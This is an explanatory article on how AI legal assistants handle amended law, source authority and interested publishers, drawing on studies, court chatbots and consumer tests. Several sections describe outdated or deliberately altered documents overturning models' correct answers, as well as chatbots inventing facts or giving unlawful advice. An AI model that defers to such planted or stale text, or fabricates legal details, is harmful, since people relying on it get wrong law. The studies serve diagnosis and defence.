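The models did worse than their outcome scores suggest. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome from memory 40% of the time, but none of those answers earned full marks for reasoning. The researchers chose questions on which the old rule gives the wrong result, so one would expect a model that confidently applies that rule to score below half.

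Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 24% partly because it was cautious. The prompt told the models to decline when they had too little information, and Claude declined 22 of the 115 questions. It got about 30% of the rest right. A tenant is better off with no answer than with a confident wrong one.

Web search, the set-up closest to an ordinary chatbot, raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's score from 24% to 63% but ChatGPT-5.1's only from 40% to 47%. It slightly lowered ChatGPT-5.2's score on older law.

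Web search also worked less well for older facts. Prior and colleagues divided the questions that need older law by whether the events came before or after 30 October 2014, the middle of the period the questions cover. With web search, answers about later events scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. No other set-up showed a significant gap. Web search probably has this gap because search engines favour newer pages, so they return the current statute even when the question concerns 2009.

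Every question in the study depends on an amendment, so the failure rates don't measure how often models get ordinary legal questions wrong. The models tested are no longer the newest, and later ones will have been trained on the 2025 amendments. But no model's training can cover a law that took effect after the training ended, so errors about new law will recur with each round of amendments.

### How a date filter works

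In Prior and colleagues' system, a question like the German tenant's goes through these steps:

1. A text pattern picks the date out of the question.
2. The model names the statute that applies, here the Civil Code.
3. The software discards every version of every section that was not in force on that date. The handwriting rule in section 574b drops out.
4. The software retrieves the six passages closest in meaning to the question, or the model chooses sections from the table of contents.
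5. The model receives the full text of those sections and writes the answer.

The assistant has to discard versions of the law that were not in force on the relevant date before it searches. Successive versions of a section often differ by a single number or word, so a search by meaning can hardly distinguish them, and the same problem arises with the deposit rules of fifty states. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for a subset of questions, accuracy dropped substantially.

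Cymbler and colleagues found an even larger effect in French tax law. They put 209 questions about past rates and thresholds to eleven models. The models got 3.0% right from memory, 2.7% when given the current text of the right article, and 98.3% when the system searched a collection of dated versions. The two low figures largely result from the study's design, since the researchers dropped any question that a model had answered from memory and nearly all those whose answer still appeared in the current text. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that even the older and smaller models in the test could find the right figure once they had the right version.

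Laypeople would probably do worse with the same system, because about 84% of the French questions mention the article number, which few people outside the legal profession would know. Finding a number in a text is easier than deciding whether an objection is valid, which may be why the German system did not get beyond 87%.

Both systems also rely on the user to supply a date. All the questions in the two studies contain one, but the tenant who typed "My landlord has not returned my deposit" gave none. Other people write "last spring" or "just after I moved in", and a pattern that looks for calendar dates will miss both. When the lookup in *Deterministic Legal Agents* finds no date, it uses the current one, which works for something that happened last week. For events that predate an amendment, it returns the wrong version of the law, and the user has no way to notice.

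A dated collection allows a better method, in which the assistant checks a section's history before deciding whether to ask for a date. If the section has not changed for ten years, the exact date of a recent event hardly matters and the assistant can answer without asking. If it changed last November, one question may be enough to identify the right version, such as "Did you sign your lease before 15 November 2025?" The previous section's rule for when to ask about place also applies here, with the history giving a rough estimate of *p*, the chance that the assistant would assume the wrong version.

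A date filter can't handle exceptions to non-retroactivity, even when it is set to the right date. If a new provision applies retroactively to protect a tenant, a filter set to the date of the facts will discard the text that governs the case. Huang and colleagues argue against relying on date filters alone for this reason. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping transitional provisions in the collection whatever date the user gives, and having the model read them first.

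### Knowing the rule about dates without applying it

Huang and colleagues used Chinese court cases to test whether models that know the law's history can work out for themselves which version applies. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes at the start of 2021, but courts kept applying the old ones to events before that date. The researchers collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the old statutes and half under the Code.

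Nine models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and had to name the provisions that applied. Running every case would have cost too much, so each model answered four random samples of 100 cases from each half. The score is the number of provisions that both the model and the court named, divided by the number that either named.

All nine models scored above 0.70 on cases under the new Code and below 0.25 on cases under the old statutes. Applying the Code to cases under the old statutes accounted for 69% to 94% of each model's errors, and the reverse mistake accounted for at most 14%.

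Ignorance of the law does not explain the models' poor results on old-law cases. When the researchers showed the models a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or an older statute, they answered correctly 88% to 100% of the time. They also scored above 80% on a short test about when the Code applies to earlier events. More reasoning time made little difference for most models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 0.03 on old-law cases at every level of reasoning effort.

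The researchers had much more success when they added a hint to consider when the events took place and whether the new law was retroactive, without saying which version to choose. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.237 to 0.416. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from about 0.14 to about 0.5, while Claude Opus 4.6 only reached about 0.1. Any developer can easily add such a reminder to the system prompt, though it would leave many old-law cases wrong.

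The size of the gap may be specific to this reform. The Civil Code is one of the most discussed laws in China, and a minor amendment to a tenancy statute would probably influence answers less. Old-law cases also make up half of the test by design, so the results do not give an error rate for everyday questions.

Prior and colleagues describe their evidence for a built-in preference for newer law as mixed. This is compatible with the finding by Huang and colleagues because the studies made different comparisons. Prior and colleagues compared earlier events with later ones when both needed a superseded version, whereas Huang and colleagues compared cases under old law with cases under new law. The German results for answers from memory are consistent with the Chinese results, since the models chose the right older version in only 12% to 35% of answers on single provisions.

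*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), also on Chinese law, divides the problem into nine smaller tasks and tests eight models on them without retrieval. The tasks fall into three groups: the dates of statutes, the order of events in a case, and whether a time limit has expired. The table compares two of the strongest models, with their built-in reasoning mode switched on.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
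|---|---|---|
| Count the days between two events in a case | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| Put four events in order | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| Decide whether a given version was in force on a date | 90.8 | 92.9 |
| Give the date on which a version took effect | 80.6 | 85.8 |
| Decide whether a legal right has expired | 69.4 | 74.4 |
| Name the version in force on a date | 58.6 | 60.6 |

The models handle dates well when they are given the dates. They do much worse when they have to recall a statute's history, and the best score at naming the version in force was 60.6%. In about 85% of the errors on that task, the model named the right statute but got the version label wrong or left it out. That marking is stricter than a layperson needs, because a tenant wants the right rule and not its official label. Still, a database can supply the versions and their dates exactly, so there is little reason to rely on the model's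 memory for them.

The scores on expired rights matter more to the public, because the answer often determines whether someone can still bring a claim. The best result in any mode was 77.2% on 180 cases, so even the best model got more than a fifth of them wrong.

### Outdated documents can overturn correct answers

Retrieval without a date filter can make a good answer worse. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions whose correct answer had changed, using dated official sources. One hundred concern law, and the rest concern medicine, software and online platform policies. The researchers first asked each question without a document and kept those the model answered correctly. They then asked those questions again with one outdated document in the prompt and counted how many answers became wrong.

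For the legal questions, the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they already knew. The outdated document overturned 34 of 55 correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 33 of 54 from Qwen2.5-72B, which is about ten times larger. It overturned 12 of 60 from Llama-3.1-8B and 26 of 75 from Llama-3.1-70B, so the larger models were no more resistant.

In a smaller comparison, apparently on the medical questions, an old document with a neutral heading overturned 37% of the small Qwen model's answers and 30% of the small Llama model's without the instruction, and 75% and 66% with it. Both models are old, but GPT-5.5 also abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading an outdated document.

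Retrieval systems often include such instructions to discourage the model from inventing things. One of Prior and colleagues' prompts likewise told models to rely solely on the legal texts provided. The instruction is sensible if the documents are current but dangerous if one of them is out of date.

Printing a date on each document is a weak remedy. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document identical and changed only the date of the question, so the document was valid in one version and superseded in the other. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in 6 of the 50 pairs and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the old rule had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 pairs and Llama in 47. When a small table gave the same information, both switched in all 50. Smaller models improved less.

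This suggests an easy change to how an assistant presents its sources to the model. It could add a line such as "this wording stopped applying on 31 December 2024" to a passage headed "Civil Code, published 2002", so that the model doesn't have to work out whether the rule still holds.

Ranking newer documents higher is less reliable. Ahmed and colleagues tried this in medicine and law, and the ranking reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It did little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents up the list. It also would not help the driver from 2017, who needs the older text.

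Most web pages about the law give a publication date at best. A law firm's article from 2023 can't show that the rule it describes ended in 2025, so the end date has to come from a record of the law itself.

### What official databases record, and where the gaps are

Some governments publish such a record. France's Légifrance gives each version of an article a start date, an end date and a status such as in force, repealed or not yet effective. Some of its tax provisions will not take effect until 2031. Germany has no public, authoritative database of past versions that software can read, so Prior and colleagues took theirs from buzer.de, a private website. (How far an assistant can rely on an unofficial copy is a matter of authority.)

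The UK's legislation database lets a reader open an Act as Parliament first passed it, as it stands now, or as it stood on a chosen date. For example, *Compulsory Purchase (Vesting Declarations) Act 1981* (2016) is the page for that Act as it stood on 10 August 2016. A label at the top marks the version as superseded on 3 February 2017, so an assistant can tell that the text suits events in late 2016 but not in March 2017. Notes under each section identify the law that made each amendment. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on the limits of legal retrieval, argues that handling time properly includes having the system identify the legal events that started and ended any version.

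The site also shows which changes its editors have yet to make. According to the banner on *Sustainable and Secure Buildings Act 2004*, the text includes every change the editors knew had taken effect by 10 August 2026, and others may follow. A separate table lists each amendment and whether the editors have applied it to the text. *Changes applied to text* explains that "Yes" means they have applied it, "Not yet" means they still have to, and "N/A" means they will not, with the reason in a note.

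The record can lag behind the law because people compile it. The editors aim to update the text within three months of an amendment taking effect, and are usually much faster. Listing the effects of a new law typically takes them four to eight weeks, or longer if the law is large. If an amendment takes effect on the day it becomes law, the page may show the old wording without a warning for the first few weeks, then with a warning until the editors insert the new text. An assistant that reads only the wording could rely on outdated text for up to three months, or longer if the editors miss their target. An assistant that also reads the warning would avoid this error for most of that period, but not in the first few weeks.

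According to the 1981 Act's page, pending changes are shown only on the latest or a future version, not on past ones. An assistant that correctly opens the version for 2016 therefore also has to open the latest version to see whether editors still have changes to apply.

Other gaps are permanent or nearly so:

- The history of most Acts on the site starts on 1 February 1991, and for Northern Ireland's own legislation on 1 January 2006.
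- The editors keep all Acts up to date, but for regulations and similar instruments this covers only those made since 2014 (2011 in Northern Ireland) and a selection of older ones.
- If a later law wholly revokes an instrument made before 2018, the site may have no past versions of it.
- A law can change what a section means or whom it covers without altering its words. The site records this in a note, so software that compares only the wording will find no difference.
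- When an amendment applies only to Wales, for example, the site may hold two versions of one section with the same start date. A date filter can't choose between them without the place.
- Court decisions can change how a statute applies, and the site does not hold case law.

Developers can deal with some of this automatically. According to *Limitations*, an undated page about the site's data feed, the feed includes a list of known changes that editors have not yet applied to each law. An assistant could check that list whenever it retrieves a section. If it finds a pending change, it can read the amending law itself, or tell the user that the text may be out of date and give the date to which the editors had checked it. (How to display such dates to readers, and whether an LLM judge notices when an answer ignores a gap in the record, are separate problems.)

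An assistant should also record what the database contained when it answered. *Deterministic Legal Agents* proposes storing two dates: the date for which the user needs the law, and the date the system looked it up. Suppose a tenant asks in January about an event in December, and in February the editors add an amendment that took effect in November. The January answer matched the database at the time but was wrong about the law. With both dates, the developer can trace the error to the late record and find everyone else who received the same answer.

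## Which sources can be relied on to state the law

A text can cover the right place and date and still misstate the law. Get Deposit Back's page is about current New York law, but nothing in section 7-108 supports the 30-day deadline it gives for landlords outside New York City. An assistant that retrieves that page along with the statute, a court guide and a Reddit thread has to know which source to rely on when they disagree.

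### An order of authority

For a layperson's question in a country such as the US or England, the usual sources rank roughly like this, from most to least authority:

| Source | Why it ranks here | Example for a deposit dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes, and court decisions that bind the court hearing the case | They are the law | Section 7-108 in New York; *Cohen v Abruzzo* |
| Regulations | An agency makes them under a power that a statute grants, and a court can strike them down if they exceed it | A housing agency's rules for subsidised flats |
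| Court and agency guidance | The issuer applies the law every day, but its guidance doesn't bind a judge | The California Courts' guide to deposits |
| Legal aid pages | People who handle these cases usually write or check them | A state legal aid group's page on deposits |
| Law firm articles | A lawyer usually writes or approves them, but care and purpose vary | Castelblanco's page on California |
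| Forum posts | Anyone can write them, from anywhere | A Reddit thread |

Statutes and binding decisions rank together as the most reliable sources because courts settle what a statute's words mean. A New York tenant who reads section 7-108 should also read *Cohen v Abruzzo*. A decision binds only lower courts in the same system, so a Texas judge doesn't have to follow *Cohen*. In France and Germany, most decisions don't formally bind later courts, although lower courts usually follow the highest courts.

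Only the first two rows have legal force. The other rows describe the law and are ranked roughly by how likely they are to describe it correctly. A specialist firm's article that quotes the current section can easily be better than a legal aid page that nobody has revised since 2019. An assistant can therefore move a page up or down within the lower rows based on evidence such as a recent review date or an exact citation. It shouldn't let any number of these pages override a statute in force, because five websites that give the same 30-day figure may have copied it from one another.

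### What authority doesn't measure

Authority is easy to confuse with accuracy, readability and official status.

A particular statement can be accurate even when its source has little authority. Castelblanco, for example, has little authority to state California law, but the 21-day figure it gives is correct. An assistant can use authority to decide which source to trust before anyone has checked, and authority matters most when sources conflict.

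The text with the most authority tends to be the hardest for a layperson to use. A page can also be too vague to help. IAALS, a research institute on the American legal system, warns that high-level information can be on the right topic but too abstract for someone who has to act.

Official status depends on who publishes a text. A city's press release is official but isn't legally binding. Justia's copy of the Texas deposit statute is unofficial, but if Justia copied it correctly, it has the legislature's exact words. A web address doesn't reliably show whether a source is official. The Stanford Legal Design Lab, which studies how people find legal help online, points out that American election offices often use .com or .org addresses instead of .gov, so a search engine can't simply send people to .gov pages.

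### Where the order is not enough

Some statutes are too terse to use alone. Section 92.103 of the Texas code identifies its exception only by section number, so a tenant who reads it won't learn that she should send the landlord a forwarding address in writing. Lone Star Land Law's article explains this plainly, although law firm articles are near the bottom of the table. An assistant can use the article to learn that the exception matters, then open section 92.107 for the rule itself.

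Guidance can also lag behind an amendment. Suppose a German ministry's leaflet from 2024 still tells tenants to object to an eviction by signed letter. The Civil Code has allowed objections by email since January 2025, so ranking the statute above the leaflet gives the right result. Now suppose the assistant has a 2024 copy of the Code and finds a 2025 leaflet that mentions email. If it ranked by type of source alone, it would follow the old statute and give the tenant the wrong rule. The assistant should rank only texts that have passed the checks on place and date. If newer guidance contradicts its copy of a statute, it should look for an amendment.

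A private database can be more complete than the official one, which is why Prior and colleagues took past versions of German statutes from buzer.de. Those texts get their authority from the German legislature, whoever hosts them, but a private host adds a risk of copying errors, such as a missed amendment or a wrong start date. A developer can reduce that risk by comparing the words that decide an answer with the official gazette, where Germany publishes each amending law. This would be manageable for one sentence about email, though laborious for a whole code.

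### What Google showed people with legal problems

Before chatbots, most people looking for law online started with a search engine. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Simple Tools Can Boost Access to Online Legal Information* describes how a Stanford lab, working with legal aid organisations in Hawaii and Florida in 2019, tested what such searches returned. The researchers searched Google for eviction, debt collection and domestic violence in words a layperson might use, such as "reasons landlord can evict" and "need advice on creditor judgments". They limited the searches to ZIP codes in the two states and recorded which kinds of site appeared on the first page of results.

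No court site reached the first page of search results. Most of the government pages were federal, such as usa.gov, and lacked the local rules a tenant or debtor would need. State legal aid sites reached the first page only for eviction. Sites ending in .com appeared almost four times as often as .org sites in eviction searches and roughly six times as often in debt searches. Domestic violence was the only topic on which .org sites appeared more often than .com sites, and only slightly. The three most frequent sites overall were a commercial legal publisher (nolo.com), a news magazine (usnews.com) and a credit card comparison site (creditcards.com).

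*Can we get legal aid websites to actually show up* (Hagan, 2021) reported the same pattern from audits that also covered contractor fraud. Commercial sites appeared most often, and the .org and .gov sites were mainly national. *Does Googling Justice Work?* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2023) turned the audits into a protocol that other researchers can repeat, which assesses whether a result concerns the searcher's problem and jurisdiction. Hagan and Al Haider found low-quality information, results from the wrong jurisdiction, and a lack of links to government or legal aid. As an example of a result from the wrong jurisdiction, IAALS describes a renter in St. Louis who is shown an article on eviction that is on topic but comes from San Francisco.

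These audits are old, and the 2019 work covered two states and one search engine. It also recorded who published each page, not whether the page was correct. A commercial legal publisher can state a rule correctly, and an accurate federal page can be useless for a state deadline. The researchers still had reason to look at publishers, because legal experts in both states identified local court and legal aid pages as the best self-help sources on each topic. Ordinary searches didn't lead to those pages.

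### What AI answers cite

AI assistants that search the web mostly don't cite the pages Google ranks highest, at least for shopping. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues gave four AI systems and Google 1,000 requests for rankings, such as the most reliable smartphones, and compared the websites each AI system cited with those in Google's top ten. They measured overlap as the number of sites on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share two sites would score 2/18, or 11%.

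In a separate test, the researchers estimated the age of the pages that three of the AI systems and Google returned for questions about electronics and cars.

| System | Overlap with Google's top ten | Median page age, electronics | Median page age, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 80 days | 162 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.6% | 62 days | 148 days |
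| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 15.2% | 90 days | 217 days |
| Google | – | 130 days | 493 days |

For more than half of the ranking requests, GPT-4o cited no site from Google's top ten. On 300 questions about electronics, community or social media pages made up 34% of Google's results, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude's. Independent media and review sites made up 41% of Google's results, 57% of GPT-4o's citations and 65% of Claude's. When the user wanted to buy something, all the AI systems cited companies' own sites much more often, and these supplied 52% to 68% of their citations.

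The models tested are no longer current, and none of the tests concerned legal rules. The source categories don't fit law well either, because a statute is neither a brand's page nor a review. The closest evidence on law is Digital Nomads HQ's Australian sample, in which Reddit threads were among the leading sources for Google's AI summaries. Forums played a much larger role there than Chen and colleagues found. The two studies covered different products, countries and subjects, so the difference mainly shows that we can't assume two AI systems use the same sources.

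Some legal disputes depend on older law, so newer pages aren't always better. The pages' ages are also uncertain, because the researchers could calculate them only for pages with a readable date, which for cars were 44% of Google's results and 61% of Claude's.

A citation doesn't guarantee that the answer came from the cited source. Chen and colleagues found that, on average, 16% of the products or brands in GPT-4o's rankings appeared in none of the passages it had retrieved. The model had supplied them from its training data. An AI assistant could supply a legal deadline in the same way and still link to a reliable page.

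### Why official texts lose out

Search engines favour pages that match the query, load quickly, work on phones and attract links from reputable sites. Hagan lists these as standard techniques for raising a page's rank, and says search engines will probably give more "authority" to a site that uses them. This authority is unrelated to legal force, so a statute doesn't rank higher because it is the law.

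Statutes are harder to find through search because their wording differs from the public's. A tenant types "how long does landlord have to give deposit back", while the Texas statute concerns the refund of a security deposit after a tenant "surrenders the premises". A commercial page that uses the tenant's question as its title and answers it in the first line will match the query better, whether the search engine compares words or meanings, and a model can copy the answer almost unchanged. Pew recommends that courts and legal aid groups write in the words people search with, but says legal aid sites rarely used such techniques before the pandemic. The manager of Minnesota's LawHelpMN.org told Pew that the budget covered only a few hours of web development a month.

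The way official sites are set up can leave an assistant with a dozen pages about a statute but not the statute itself. A writer on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, searched for a section of California law and found commercial publishers first and second, with the legislature's own page third. The official result was the least informative of the three, and the writer couldn't tell from it whether it was the right section. Some public databases also show a statute only after the visitor fills in a search form, so a crawler (the software that collects pages for a search engine) has no link to follow. Others block automated visitors.

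As a remedy, Hagan's team proposed labels that legal help sites can add to their code. The labels identify the legal problem a page covers, the jurisdiction it applies to and who runs the service. A search engine could use them to send the St. Louis renter to Missouri pages. They would also help an AI assistant, but only if publishers fill them in honestly and search systems read them.

Developers can already have an assistant search in two steps, first using plain-language pages to find the relevant statute and then opening the statute to check the rule. Get Deposit Back's page, for example, links to the official text of section 7-108. An assistant that followed the link would have found a 14-day deadline with no exception for Buffalo.

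### False law that looks real

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether capable models notice when a document misstates the law, using 1,127 multiple-choice questions on European Union law. Each question is about how one EU act affects another, such as whether the later act repeals the earlier one or extends its validity. A language model wrote the questions, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones.

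Seven models answered the questions from memory, then with the true texts of the acts, and then with altered texts. The alterations changed dates, exceptions or the relationship between provisions, or added misleading background, so that the text implied a wrong answer without stating it outright. The prompt allowed the models to disregard material that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading. The researchers ran a similar test with medical questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

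| Model | Law, from memory | Law, true text | Law, altered text | Medicine, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 18.8 |

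True texts raised every model's accuracy, and altered texts pushed all but one below the 25% expected from random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% of the questions correctly without any document but only 14.0% with the altered ones. Accuracy dropped especially sharply on questions about implied repeal, where a new law displaces an old one without expressly repealing it. On these, Gemini fell from 98.8% with the true texts to 4.7% with the altered ones.

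A small amount of false material caused most of the drop in performance. GPT-OSS 20B scored 88.4% on the true texts but 35.7% when the researchers altered only a fifth of the passages.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models defer to false authority more in law than in medicine, and that larger models defer more than smaller ones. Their figures support this only in part. Four of the seven models did worse on altered medical texts than on altered legal ones, and the difference between the fields comes mostly from the two GPT-OSS models. Those two performed almost equally on altered legal texts despite their different sizes, and the larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one. Larger models did lose more accuracy when the texts were altered, but partly because they had scored higher on the true texts.

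The test is also harsh. The documents were altered to mislead, the models had to choose among four options, and a model given only a forged statute has little except memory to check it against. Most of the models are small, and none is among today's strongest. Still, an ordinary web page can mislead a model by accident, as the outdated documents did in Ahmed and colleagues' tests. Developers should therefore establish where a text came from before the model reads it. If a page presents a passage as a quotation from section 7-108, the software can fetch the section from the New York State Senate's site and compare the wording.

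### Limiting an assistant to vetted sources

The usual remedy is to restrict the assistant to approved documents. The developer collects these documents, has the software search only them, and instructs the model to answer only from the search results. The software can enforce the search restriction, but the model might not follow the instruction about answering.

In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, telling GPT-4o to use only the retrieved passages made its answers more consistent, though consistent answers can still be wrong. The model ranked obscure items, such as family law firms in Toronto, from a set of passages. When the researchers shuffled the passages, items moved an average of 4.15 places. When they also gave the instruction, the average fell to 0.46.

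The Alaska Court System has tried this approach in public. Its chatbot, AVA, answers questions about probate, the court process for distributing a dead person's property. According to the court's FAQ page, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the chatbot draws only on the court's own web pages and links to the pages it used for each answer. It doesn't cover other states' laws or other kinds of cases, and it doesn't tell people what to do. The court tells users that the chatbot may make mistakes and that they should check the linked pages.

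The Alaska court system's chatbot was supposed to use only approved material, but it still invented information. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) reported that when the team asked during development where to get legal help, the chatbot suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, though the state has none. Aubrie Souza, a consultant on the project from the National Center for State Courts, said that such errors occurred with every model they tried. The team had planned to finish in three months but took more than fifteen.

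To test the chatbot, AVA, the team wrote 91 questions, such as which form transfers a dead relative's car. Staff put each one to AVA, recorded the reply and judged its accuracy and clarity, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. LawDroid, which built AVA, then improved the answers. Marking all 91 by hand took too long, so the team cut the list to 16 according to NBC News, or 15 according to the podcast. It kept some questions that AVA had previously got wrong, some complicated ones and some basic ones that people would probably ask often.

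A list this short can catch a fault that returns after an update, but it can't establish a low error rate. If an assistant gets a share *e* of all questions wrong, its chance of answering *n* randomly chosen questions correctly is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 17%, it would still pass all 16 about one time in twenty. With an error rate of about 3%, it would have the same chance of passing all 91. AVA's questions weren't a random sample, and the developer had used the 91 to improve the answers, so a good score on them would be weaker evidence of how it handles questions the team hadn't thought of.

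The court lowered its goal for AVA before launching it in January 2026. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, had wanted it to match the staff who help people by phone. Marz told NBC News that the team wasn't confident AVA could do that, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete.

Thomson Reuters reports a more impressive result for another legal chatbot, which reached 99% accuracy in legal conversations after repeated testing and refinement. By the same formula, showing that an assistant is wrong less than 1% of the time would take about 300 random questions without an error. The figure also depends on who marks the answers and whether they count an answer that omits an exception as accurate. For example, markers could disagree about a Texas answer that gives the 30-day deadline but leaves out the forwarding-address requirement.

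New York City's MyCity chatbot, released in 2023 to explain city rules to business owners, fared worse. *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (The Markup, 2026) describes tests that The Markup and another newsroom, THE CITY, ran in 2024. The chatbot told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and told landlords they could refuse tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It failed to give the correct minimum wage. It also said shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

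Two of those answers would be right in much of the United States, since federal law doesn't require shops to take cash and generally doesn't require private landlords to accept vouchers. The chatbot may have been giving general American law instead of the city's, although the tests can't show the cause. The journalists published examples but no error rate, so we don't know how often it failed. A business owner had good reason to trust it, because it was on the city's own website.

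Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot*, reported that the city still had the chatbot online days after the first story. By then, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), Mayor Eric Adams had acknowledged the problems, and the site told visitors to "not use its responses as legal or professional advice". The city later improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. Building the chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", and by 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down.

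Restricting AVA's sources settled some of the checks, because the sources all concern Alaska and the court publishes them. They are still guidance, so they rank below the probate statutes they explain, and they are reliable only if the court revises them when the law changes. An outdated approved page is especially risky because the model has no other source that could contradict it.

Software can find some of the remaining errors. Before showing an answer, it can check each number, deadline and institution against the passages the model received, and remove any that don't appear there. This check would have removed the reference to the Alaskan law school. It wouldn't catch a missing exception, because nothing in the answer is false.

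A narrow collection also leaves some questions unanswered. If someone's mother died in Anchorage and owned a cabin in Washington, the cabin may need a separate court process in Washington, which AVA has no information about. Its FAQ refers people with questions about other areas of Alaskan law to the court's self-help pages. A general assistant could search more widely for an answer about the cabin, as long as it tells the user that the answer comes from outside the approved collection and takes any deadline from Washington's own statute or courts.

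## When the publisher of a source gains from the answer

The Alaska court has little to gain from what people do after reading its probate guide, but most publishers of legal pages have more at stake. To find a page's source interest, an assistant can list what a reader might do next (call a firm, buy a form, write a letter, give up) and work out who earns or saves money from each choice.

Whether a publisher gains from an answer is a separate question from whether the answer is correct. Get Deposit Back gives a false deadline that profits nobody, while Castelblanco gives a correct one that may bring the firm clients. A source can also be both interested and authoritative. A government body, for example, can be among the best sources on a rule and also be the reader's opponent.

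### Four publishers and what they gain

Suppose a passenger in Leeds has whiplash after a car crash and asks how long they have to claim. An injury firm's page gives three years, the usual limit in England and Wales, and invites the reader to call. The page is accurate, but it leaves out Official Injury Claim, a free online service that lets people with minor injuries from road accidents claim without a lawyer. If the firm takes a quarter of a £1,000 payment, the omission costs the passenger £250. Some passengers would still do better with a lawyer, for instance if the insurer denies fault, but they can't compare the two options without knowing the free service exists.

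The California Apartment Association writes its guide to deposits for landlords. A landlord who returns a deposit late can lose money, so the association has good reason to state the 21-day deadline correctly. Landlords' and tenants' interests conflict where the law leaves room for judgment, such as what counts as ordinary wear and tear. The guide is also unlikely to encourage tenants to claim the penalty of up to twice the deposit that California allows when a landlord keeps a deposit in bad faith.

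HMRC, the UK tax authority, explains how to appeal against its decisions, and it keeps more money if people don't appeal. Its page is still a good source for the deadline, usually 30 days, because HMRC applies that deadline. When the dispute is over what a tax statute means, though, HMRC's guidance gives one side's reading, which a tribunal may reject. A law firm's article about a recent tribunal decision could then be more useful, even though it has less authority.

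A legal aid charity earns nothing from a tenant's decision to fight or settle, but it exists to help tenants, and its funders may count how many it helps. Its page may cover the landlord's best arguments only briefly, though a tenant needs to know them before going to court. How much an interest matters also depends partly on who is asking, since a landlord who got an answer drawn from the same page would have the same problem as a tenant reading the landlords' guide.

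Many popular American legal websites belong to none of these groups. They publish free articles and earn money by selling documents, carrying advertisements or passing enquiries to lawyers. Financial websites do something similar. A credit card comparison site that explains debt collection typically earns a commission when a reader takes out a card, though someone in debt seldom needs one.

### Paid services beside free ones

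In September 2025, Which? tested six AI tools by asking how to check a tax code and claim a refund from HMRC. ChatGPT and Perplexity listed links to commercial refund companies beside the government service, which lets anyone claim directly for free. Which? calls these companies notorious for high fees and spurious extra charges, and it has seen reports of some submitting fraudulent or deliberately incomplete claims. A company that kept 40% of a £500 refund would cost the taxpayer £200.

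Experts at Which? marked 228 answers, because Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions. They scored accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which mainly meant clear warnings. Perplexity scored highest, with 71 out of 100, although it was one of the two tools that listed the refund companies. A tool can evidently score well overall and still have a problem with interested sources.

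Some answers about delayed flights also seemed to favour airlines too much, suggesting that an airline owes compensation only if it is directly at fault. The actual rule excuses airlines in extraordinary circumstances, but a routine technical fault usually doesn't qualify, even if nobody was careless. Which? didn't trace where the answers came from, so we can't tell whether they relied on the airlines' own web pages. Copilot made a mistake in the passenger's favour, claiming that a cancelled or delayed flight always means a full refund. The evidence about refund companies is stronger, because the answers included their links.

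The developers have since replaced the models behind these tools. Which? doesn't seem to have repeated the tests, so it is unclear how often current assistants list such companies.

Listings and review sites are a different kind of interested source. In the Blind Justice UK tests, chatbots that drew on them recommended a firm in Doncaster that had been penalised and one in Maidenhead that had closed. The charity's founder, Edward Romain, reportedly also asked whether a firm in Norwich was a good choice. None of the chatbots mentioned that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) had fined the firm for failing to replace clients' money.

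When the chatbots mentioned the SRA, they mainly referred to the "SRA-regulated" badge that review sites display as a mark of standing. The badge is little evidence of quality, because the SRA regulates every firm of solicitors in England and Wales, including the ones it fines. Pages that promote firms tend to mention that a firm is regulated but leave out any fines, which the firm doesn't want to advertise.

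The regulator makes the gap worse by taking its decisions offline after three years. Blind Justice UK wants the regulator to stop removing them and to publish sanctions as data that software can read. It also wants AI developers to have their chatbots check the SRA's register. Blind Justice UK is a campaigning charity and ran only a few tests, but anyone can repeat them in a few minutes.

### Whose pages AI systems cite

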